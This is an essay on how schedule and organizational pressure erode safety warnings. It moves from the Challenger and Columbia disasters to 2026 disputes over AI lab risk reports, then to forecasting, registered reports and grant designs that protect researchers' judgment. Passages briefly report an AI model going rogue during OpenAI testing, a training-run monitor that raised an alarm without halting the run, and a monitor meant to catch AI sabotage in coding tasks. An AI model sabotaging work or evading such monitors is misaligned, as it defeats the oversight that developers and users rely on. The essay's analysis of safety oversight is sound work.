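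At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called the shuttle program manager one level above them. They discussed rough seas that threatened the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the O-rings. The officials who gave final approval the next morning didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove it wasn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The engineers' worry was reasonable but hard to quantify, so they could not meet that standard.

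The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Marshall's managers were not under that kind of commercial pressure, but their agency had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. The Commission also looked into rumors that the White House wanted a launch before the president's State of the Union address, and found no outside pressure.

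### What the charts left out

Thiokol's engineers compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

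(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the strength of the evidence a little, since the Commission knew where to look and could choose the dividing line afterward. But all the data existed on the night of the teleconference.

Pressure to launch does not easily explain the mistake, because the people who made it were arguing against the launch and had no motive to weaken their own case. The deadline probably still mattered, because they had only a few hours to prepare their charts. An AI evaluator who has a weekend to explain a strange test result could make the same error by looking only at the runs in which the model misbehaved.

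### How damage became normal

The O-rings had shown damage since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Each time, NASA and Thiokol studied the damage, judged it tolerable and went on flying. In July 1985 Marshall formally restricted launches because of the damage, but Mulloy then waived the restriction before every flight, including Challenger's last.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked the reasoning in an appendix to its report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way through one ring. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows they don't understand the bridge, and it is poor evidence of how much margin is left.

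Feynman also asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The managers, who were further from the hardware and closer to the budget, gave far less accurate estimates. This doesn't establish why. They may have believed what their position required, or they may have received summaries that left out the bad news.

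### Foam strikes and requests for pictures

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle reentered the atmosphere on February 1, and all seven people on board died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come loose on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which pictures existed, although the original design requirements did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle.

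Over the years NASA had come to treat the strikes as a matter of repairs between flights. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They assigned someone to study it and later moved the study's deadline to after Columbia's flight.

Engineers who reviewed the launch film wanted better pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The Board counted three separate requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had one canceled after it reached the Defense Department. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a requirement for pictures and found no one who did, but she had not asked the engineers analyzing the damage. Those engineers then heard that they would have to show a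 mandatory need, which they couldn't do without pictures, so once again engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who had asked for pictures, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it up the chain of command.

The analysts used a computer model that engineers had calibrated on much smaller debris. The Board reprinted one of their slides, whose title referred reassuringly to "conservatism" in the test data. A line near the bottom gave the volume of the foam ramp on the tank as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces in the tests. An engineering manager passed on the conclusion orally at the mission management meeting on January 24, leaving out most of the uncertainty, and Ham repeated it for people who had trouble hearing. By then the finding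 was that there was no safety issue, only perhaps some repair work after landing.

NASA had promised to complete a core stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. The Board concluded that the schedule had influenced decisions about foam, because a serious investigation after the October strike would have delayed later flights. Senior managers told investigators that they had felt no undue pressure, while many people lower down had felt considerable pressure. Both groups may have been sincere, since the people who set a deadline usually don't have to explain why it will be missed.

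Ham also seems to have believed that nothing could be done about serious damage during the flight. That belief alone would have made pictures seem pointless, even without schedule pressure. But the Board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

### Pressure from above or ordinary procedure

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that neither they nor the engineers had seen themselves as taking a forbidden risk. She had started her research expecting to confirm the common account, in which managers knew the risk and overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule.

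Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance. A group properly studies a small departure from what it expected and accepts it, and the accepted case becomes the standard for judging the next, slightly worse one. The O-ring damage went through tests, calculations and formal readiness reviews each time. Waivers were a recognized procedure within the rules, with their own paperwork. Someone who saw only the final step, from a fairly badly damaged ring to a launch in the cold, would be shocked, but nobody inside NASA saw it in isolation.

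She interprets the teleconference in a similar way. Marshall expected engineering arguments to come with numbers, and Thiokol's argument about cold was mostly qualitative. It also contradicted earlier reviews, where Thiokol had told NASA that the joint was an acceptable risk. Tough questioning was normal at Marshall, and its managers would have been just as hard on a weak argument for launching.

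If pressure from above caused the decision, we would expect people to have known they were breaking the rules, and to have decided differently without a deadline. The long record of formally accepted damage supports Vaughan's interpretation, because much of it dates from before the schedule was at its tightest. It is harder for her to explain the private half hour at Thiokol, when the managers reversed a written recommendation without any new data, just after an important customer had objected to it. Mason's remark about hats also suggests he knew that the engineering answer differed from the management one.

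Vaughan still gives pressure a role. She argues that tight budgets and an ambitious schedule shaped what NASA regarded as an acceptable risk, years before managers and engineers argued on a conference call. If she is right, pressure to show impact did its damage slowly, by changing what people considered normal, and telling managers not to bully engineers would have done little good.

Like the Nokia interviews, both interpretations start from a known disaster. Nobody has studied NASA's uneventful flights as carefully as these two accidents, so we cannot tell how often weakening a warning was a mistake. The accidents are good evidence that warnings can be weakened in these ways, but poor evidence of how much a deadline raises the risk.

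### Twelve launches at OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. That is an average of at least one launch every three and a half months.

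Robinson wrote that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. The failures this produces get larger as systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that he cited OpenAI's failure to keep an AI from going rogue during testing. He also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, which is closer to Vaughan's account of NASA than to the account that blames reckless managers.

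A Chinese summary of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, is sensational but includes more of its argument. According to the summary, Robinson wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He also described a case where a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, and people stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. There too, work continued by default until someone intervened. But a badly designed alarm would explain the delay just as well as a hurry to finish.

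OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. There is some evidence for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So at least once, bad test results reached the people who could stop a launch. OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

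Robinson's criticism supports the claim that deadlines leave too little time for care. It is weaker evidence that deadlines distort the reports, because Reuters quotes him on pace and method, not on a particular finding that somebody softened. A safety report can describe a model accurately even if the company then releases the model with inadequate safeguards.

Robinson also offers explanations other than pressure. According to 新智元, he blames Silicon Valley's confidence that it can fix whatever goes wrong, and says he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. Constantin quotes his summary of the problem: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". If staff lack the knowledge, hiring people who have it would help more than adding a month before each launch. Robinson may also disagree with OpenAI about how dangerous the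 models are. Someone who thinks a failure would be as bad as a reactor accident will find almost any launch schedule too fast.

OpenAI's safety leadership has changed often, which could make its risk reports better or worse. Gizmodo lists several departures since 2024, including Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and, most recently, Johannes Heidecke. According to WIRED, Heidecke's staff will now answer to Mia Glaese, a vice president. A new leader may not know which oddities worried her predecessor, but she also hasn't had years to get used to them.

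The sources offer little evidence for separating commercial pressure from mission pressure at OpenAI. A launch brings in revenue and helps the company keep up with its rivals. Staff who believe that OpenAI should be the one to develop powerful AI would want to launch soon even without commercial pressure.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest case of a caveat disappearing between versions of an AI risk report involves Anthropic. In August 2026, the company published a *Risk Report* (2026) that covered, among other dangers, the possibility that AI speeds up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the public version, Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into the company's products, and research was significantly faster than it would have been without AI, but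 not yet twice as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of Anthropic's report as well as the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the public version, Anthropic wrote only that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

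The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but leaving out the uncertainty matters. If the 1.97 is about as uncertain as METR's later estimate from benchmark scores, which had a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, there is about a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, perhaps to a third. A reader of the public report could reasonably have thought the chance was close to zero.

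METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But the two organizations disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones. The threshold applies in either case, so the statement settled the practical question, but it did not establish who had been right about July.

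### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

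They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate was 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

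Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The officials who approved Challenger's launch were not told that information was missing.

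Caveats can also get lost when no product launch is at stake. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls METR's loose remark about 1.3 and 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, which sounds like the result of a calculation. He then mentions a simple extrapolation in which fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. He has no product to sell and leans toward alarm, so a lost caveat is not by itself a sign of pressure to reassure.

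### Why the caveat may have disappeared

Anthropic's researchers had evidently considered the uncertainty, since the private report included it. Whatever went wrong was in the public wording rather than their judgment. The table lists the main explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to reassure | The lost caveat was the alarming one | Anthropic published worse news in the same report |
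| Editing error | A short public text easily loses a qualification | The lost sentence bore on an important threshold |
| Honest disagreement | The evidence supports several interpretations | Anthropic's own private text accepted that 2 was plausible |
| Confidentiality | Anthropic redacted evidence about research speed for this reason | "Roughly two" would hardly have revealed more than "not yet two" |
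| Commercial interest | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares | Investors might welcome faster progress |

Anthropic disclosed a good deal against its own interest, which weighs against the idea that pressure to reassure shaped its reporting. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), and kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction. It also admitted that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, adds that this led Anthropic to downgrade its verdict from February. The gap had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. The February report was therefore too optimistic because Anthropic didn't know the facts,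 which more courage would not have fixed.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He approved only on the assumption that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst of it, which outsiders can't check.

Honest disagreement is more plausible than it looks, partly because the two organizations were measuring different things. METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, without AI it would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate. AI is therefore making research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Counting any help AI was already giving in the earlier period would raise that figure. METR's estimate also describes October, when the models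 were better than in July. But neither point explains why a doubt that Anthropic had expressed privately was missing from the public text.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticized the February report for relying on a staff survey, which rarely produces well-calibrated answers, and for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published its review both with and without them. A company that revises its argument after outside criticism is doing more than bolstering its position, but by August Anthropic had every reason to know that readers would care about partial acceleration.

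Anthropic had the right to veto METR's whole review of a different section of the August report, the one on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This supports Anthropic's explanation that it redacts information useful to competitors rather than bad news, but only weakly, because these reviewers had seen nothing beyond the internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to give away.

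None of these sources describes Anthropic's authors rushing to meet a date, or a manager asking them to drop the caveat. One lost sentence isn't enough to tell carelessness from a motive, but drafts would help. If ten qualifications disappeared between the internal and public text, and nine of them had made the models look more dangerous, careless editing alone would produce such a lopsided result only about 1 percent of the time.

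Commercial and mission pressure are also hard to separate here, because both give a company reason to make the same redactions. It might hide what makes its research faster because it wants to stay ahead of its competitors, or because it fears that sharing the information with them would fuel a reckless race.

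## Ways of funding and evaluating research that protect judgment

Outsiders learned that a caveat was missing from Anthropic's public report only because METR had also read the private version. Few research projects have an outside reader with that access, so protecting researchers' judgment depends mostly on how people fund and review their work. Reviewers can score a team's predictions as well as its reasoning. Before anyone knows a study's result, a journal can promise to publish it. A funder can make grants long enough for a researcher to fail once and try again, or judge people by several weak measures that are hard to optimize for.

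No AI safety funder, institute or laboratory seems to have published results from using any of these designs in 2025 or 2026. The evidence comes mainly from psychology, the life sciences and the records of two grantmakers.

### Scoring predictions as well as reasoning

In hybrid evaluation, reviewers check whether a team's beliefs about its own subject turned out to be right and separately grade how the team reached them. These assessments replace the number of papers as the proxy for impact. In the forecasting tournament, individuals evaluated in both ways were about as accurate as those evaluated on accuracy alone, and readers acted on their explanations more often.

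Take a team that is building a monitor, an AI system that watches another AI's coding work for sabotage. When it applies for a year's funding, it writes two pages on its method. They explain why it chose this monitor over the alternatives, what could make a good test score misleading, and which result would lead it to give up. The team also makes three forecasts. A year later, the record might look like this:

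| Forecast | Team's probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June, the monitor catches at least 80 percent of the sabotage that outside testers hide in 200 coding tasks | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| By September, another group reproduces the main result from the team's code | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| The share caught falls by more than 20 points on the first major model released after June | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

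The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the team would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Reviewers should grade the two pages before they see these outcomes, so that bad luck doesn't affect how they judge the method. They can then ask about the two misses, which both came from overrating the monitor. Counting papers would not have revealed this, because the team could have published a paper about the monitor anyway.

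The score alone should not decide whether the team gets more money. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the squared error on a forecast of probability p has a standard deviation of

|2p − 1| × √(p(1 − p))

For these three forecasts, luck moves the average score by about 0.09 in either direction, while a calibrated team can expect to beat a team that gives every forecast the same probability by less than 0.03. A funder would need more than 100 such forecasts to tell the two teams apart with any confidence, so it would have to pool forecasts over several years or many grantees.

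Teams can also raise their scores by choosing easy questions. Someone who gives a 99 percent chance of publishing a blog post, and then publishes it, gets a nearly perfect score. To prevent this, the funder could ask an outsider to forecast the same events and give the team credit only for beating the outsider's forecasts. Questions that depend mostly on chance or politics are also a poor choice. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on such tasks and sometimes made them worse.

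### What two grantmakers learned from keeping score

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, applies part of this idea to its own staff. It began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Internal Forecasts*). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes they fund and had scored 743 of them as true or false (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

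The average squared error was 0.217. One can split this into three parts:

error = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty
0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The forecasts were only slightly miscalibrated, so staff had a fair idea of how much they knew. But resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, was low compared with its maximum of 0.25, so staff could not often tell which grantees would meet their goals. Prieto suggests this is probably because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

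Staff were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight such forecasts had come due, but if each event had really had a 95 percent chance, the probability of five or fewer happening would have been less than 1 percent.

These figures don't show that forecasting improved anyone's grants, because there was no comparison group. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Some predictions still used approval as a proxy for impact. For example, one was that staff would want to renew the grant, and another was that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good".

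GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar effort at a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health. Of 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. GiveWell found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. It also could not score some forecasts on time because they depended on analyses it had not yet done. Long-range forecasts are even harder to score. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that many past forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to judge. A safety team should therefore choose questions that somebody will answer within the year anyway.

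Writing three forecasts takes an afternoon, but grading the reasoning takes more time. In the tournament, Chang and colleagues had about 11 trained raters judge each explanation without seeing the writer's name or probability. If 11 people each spent an hour on every proposal, a funder with 100 grantees would need 1,100 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. With so few AI safety grantmakers, two or three raters per proposal is more realistic, but their grades would be less reliable.

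### Promising publication before the results

Registered reports make it easier for researchers to report bad news. As Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Reviewers may not later object to the approved methods or reject the finished paper because its results are dull.

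The best-known evidence comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021), who checked whether psychology papers supported the first hypothesis they tested. Ordinary papers did so 96 percent of the time and registered reports 44 percent of the time. If a share π of hypotheses is true, studies detect a true effect with probability W, and they report a false one with probability α, then

share of positive results = πW + (1 − π)α

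With the conventional statistical power of 80 percent and false positive rate of 5 percent, a field whose every hypothesis was true would get positive results 80 percent of the time. A rate of 96 percent suggests that many negative results went unpublished, or that researchers rewrote their hypotheses to fit the data. On the same assumptions, a rate of 44 percent would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

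The comparison has several selection problems. Researchers may save their riskiest ideas for registered reports, since a journal will publish them whatever the result, and the format may attract unusually careful people. O'Mahony (2023) adds in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that only three journals in the sample published both kinds of paper. Researchers may also put their most successful hypothesis first in ordinary papers. Most of these problems could make the registered figure too low, but they don't explain why the ordinary figure is above 80 percent. Putting the most successful hypothesis first might explain part of it, and that is itself a mild form of selective reporting.

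O'Mahony tried to make the comparison fairer by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and by counting every hypothesis. Among papers that stated hypotheses, the average share of hypotheses with full or partial support was 46 percent in registered reports and 78 percent in ordinary papers. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. Because authors chose their own format, O'Mahony does not claim that registration caused the difference.

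Even if it did, registration may improve readers' judgment more than researchers'. A scientist can privately draw the right conclusion from a failed experiment but never publish the result, which leads everyone else to overestimate how well the method works. A plan also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes a check of 385 preregistered studies and registered reports. Of the 92 that had led to published papers so far, only 15 fully kept to their plans.

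The main drawback of Registered Reports is the time they take. Chambers and Tzavella mention the wait for the first review and the large samples that many journals require. *Nature* first offered the format in 2023 (Cambridge Neuroscience, *Nature welcomes Registered Reports*, 2023). It had only recently reached its first completed report when it extended the format to all its disciplines in June 2026 (Research Information, *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*). The extension covers engineering and comparisons of methods (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026), so it could in principle include some AI safety experiments.

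Accepting papers on their design would suit a study of whether a known lie detector for AI models works on models its inventors never tried. It would suit early exploration badly, because the researcher doesn't yet know what to measure. An organizer of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, made this objection when a reader asked about the idea in the discussion of *An alignment journal coming soon* by MacKinlay and Riedel. The organizer considered it a low priority, partly because the journal would concentrate on theory. The organizer accepted that selective reporting was a problem, but expected authors who disliked compulsory preregistration to publish elsewhere.

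The Alignment Journal asks for more negative results, including refutations and failed attempts to formalize an idea. But it declines tests of models' capabilities or tendencies that lack a conceptual advance, and these are among the studies where a promise to publish would help most. Another reader of the announcement mentioned complaints that people who build more capable AI report only their successes, and that safety researchers pick the most alarming failures.

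AI safety also has a problem that psychology mostly lacks, which is that some results could be dangerous to publish. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a short forum post, points out that nobody should have to publish such a result because of an earlier promise. If researchers register a plan and then go silent, others may infer from the silence what they found. The post concludes that a registry would probably not be worth the effort and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. An intermediate option is to promise to publish whether a method worked and let an independent reviewer decide which details to withhold.

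A full registered report would take too long for someone on a 12-week fellowship. The lightest version Binney (2025) describes is to upload a plan to a public repository before analyzing the data. This makes it harder to rewrite the hypothesis later, but researchers are still rewarded for positive results because the plan comes with no outside review or promise of publication.

### Grants that survive a failed start

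Longer grants address the need to keep showing impact, which is the first step of the argument. A researcher might have a familiar method that produces a publishable result in 70 percent of years. She could instead spend a year on a new method that has a 20 percent chance of working, and go back to the old one if it fails.

| When the funder reviews her | Chance of a result with the familiar method | Chance of a result if she tries the new one first |
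|---|---|---|
| After one year | 70% | 20% |
| After three years | 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% | 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 93% |

Trying the new method puts her at a disadvantage of 50 percentage points under a one-year review, but fewer than five under a three-year review. The longer review works only if she trusts the funder. As Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, told MIT News, a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

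Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the idea in *Incentives and Creativity*. They followed 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, had appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first renewal. The comparison group had won prestigious early-career awards and depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which are usually shorter and tied to defined projects.

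Up to 2006, scientists appointed to the institute published 39 percent more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Scientists who had started to take bigger risks would be expected to produce more of both.

The economists compared each scientist's output before and after appointment, and gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records resembled those of appointees. This corrects only for differences that appear in the records. The institute's selectors could also read research plans and hear from colleagues, so they may have picked people who were about to make a breakthrough. Appointees also had more flops, which counts against this explanation, because selectors who were simply good at spotting winners would not have picked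 people who went on to fail more. However, the selectors could still have picked people who were already inclined to take risks.

Even if the matching was perfect, the study could not isolate the effect of patience, because appointees also received generous funding, freedom to change direction and a famous name, which attracts citations. The best evidence for relying less on proxy measures also depends partly on citations, which are a proxy measure.

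The benefits may be smaller in AI safety, where many of the people reviewed most often are newcomers, whereas the scientists in this study had already shown they could run a laboratory. Long grants also leave less room for new people. A funder that can pay 50 salaries could take on 50 newcomers every year with one-year grants, but only ten a year with five-year grants. If the funder is bad at predicting who will do well, trying five times as many people may be worth more than giving each person more time.

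### Measures that are hard to aim for

A funder can also keep its measures but reduce the reward for gaming any one of them. Suppose padding a publication list raises a grantee's chance of renewal by 12 percentage points when the funder is known to count papers. If the funder instead picks one of four measures at random after the work is done, padding raises that chance by only 3 points on average. Work that does well on all four measures still gets its full reward. This method depends on the measures having different weaknesses. It achieves little if the four are papers, citations, downloads and likes, because publicity raises them all.

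This design has the least evidence of the four. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures rather than one, but they did not test rotation. Chang and colleagues told forecasters who were held accountable for their process roughly how the activity score worked, but not which activities counted or what the formula was. That group was the least accurate of the three, so the study does not show that keeping a formula secret works.

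Hidden or changing measures may also seem arbitrary, and Tetlock's reviews suggest that people try less hard for an audience they consider illegitimate. A funder that changes its measures every year will find it harder to tell whether grantees are improving. A simpler option is to collect the numbers, discuss them with grantees and leave them out of renewal decisions. Information alone was enough to raise profits in the retail chain.

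Using reviewers whose views authors can't predict has more support, because people think more self-critically when they don't know what their audience believes. The Alignment Journal plans something similar. It will draw reviewers from the whole research community, keep them anonymous during review, and usually invite no more than one whom the author suggested. But it will also announce submissions publicly and let researchers nominate themselves as reviewers, which could bring in people who already favor or oppose a paper unless editors are careful.

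The journal also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 each, with more for fast or excellent work. It expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper. By its own estimate, a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so this would add 1.5 to 6 percent. Paying more for excellent reviews gives reviewers a new measure to aim for, since they may learn what a particular editor likes. The organizers say they will change or scrap the payments if they backfire. They tried a smaller version at a 2025 conference, but had not yet surveyed the participants when they announced these plans.

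### If there isn't time

Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years may object that there isn't time for these protections, and the objection is strongest against long grants. If each year brings a 20 percent chance that events make a research question irrelevant, a result that arrives in one year keeps 80 percent of its value on average, and one that arrives in five years keeps 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The slower result would have to be about 2.4 times as valuable to be worth the wait. At 5 percent a year, it would have to be only about 1.2 times as valuable.

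Tolerance for failure only helps if researchers have time for a second attempt, but that doesn't always take years. An AI researcher could run an experiment in a weekend, while a biologist may wait months for a result. Marius Hobbhahn compares three months in AI to three years elsewhere, which, taken literally, would turn the Howard Hughes institute's five years into five months. That is probably too short, because thinking doesn't speed up as much as computing does. A grant of 12 to 18 months that doesn't depend on the first idea working might provide much of the benefit. Forecasts and uploaded plans take only hours, so short timelines are a weak reason to skip them.

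Even a researcher with three years of secure funding could spend two of them on a question that stopped mattering in the first. The Howard Hughes averages already include any scientists who did this, but Howard Hughes scientists had long records of managing themselves. For newcomers, a funder could guarantee the salary but not the project. Reviewers would look at the forecasts and the team's own conditions for giving up. They could tell a researcher to drop an idea without ending her income, so she would have much less reason to defend it.

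MATS could test the effect of grant length at little extra cost because its extensions already vary in length. About 90 people probably get an extension after a summer round. MATS could randomly assign half of those willing to six months and half to twelve, then compare how risky their projects were and how accurately they forecast their own results. With 45 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller one would take several rounds.

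## Ways of protecting dissent and bad news

Better grants and reviews give a researcher less reason to hide a failure, but she still needs someone to tell. In many organizations the only route runs through her own managers. If a caveat has a 41 percent chance of surviving four summaries, adding a second route that works 60 percent of the time raises the chance that it arrives by at least one of them to

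1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 76%

This assumes the two routes fail for different reasons. A safety hotline adds very little as a second route if it forwards its messages to the manager who ignored the original warning.

### An authority that can stop work

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA's safety staff got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the manager of the booster project could not have waived the launch restriction on his own boosters before the Challenger disaster.

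One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Engineers outside a submarine project decide which options are technically acceptable, and the project's manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, may choose only among those. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified. The record is striking, but submarines and crew training also changed a great deal over the period.

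In 2003, NASA opened a center whose engineers investigate technical concerns on a separate budget. NASA later gave its chief engineer and safety chief their own lines of authority, and wrote down a procedure for taking a disagreement up one level at a time, as far as the head of the agency.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned part of the fuel tank's foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would tighten the schedule for later flights. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

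The safe landing doesn't show who was right. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew what his safety chief thought. The reform got the warning to him without giving the people who issued it the final decision.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions and lost none, after losing 2 of the first 113. If the risk had not changed at all, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been

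(111/113)²² ≈ 68%

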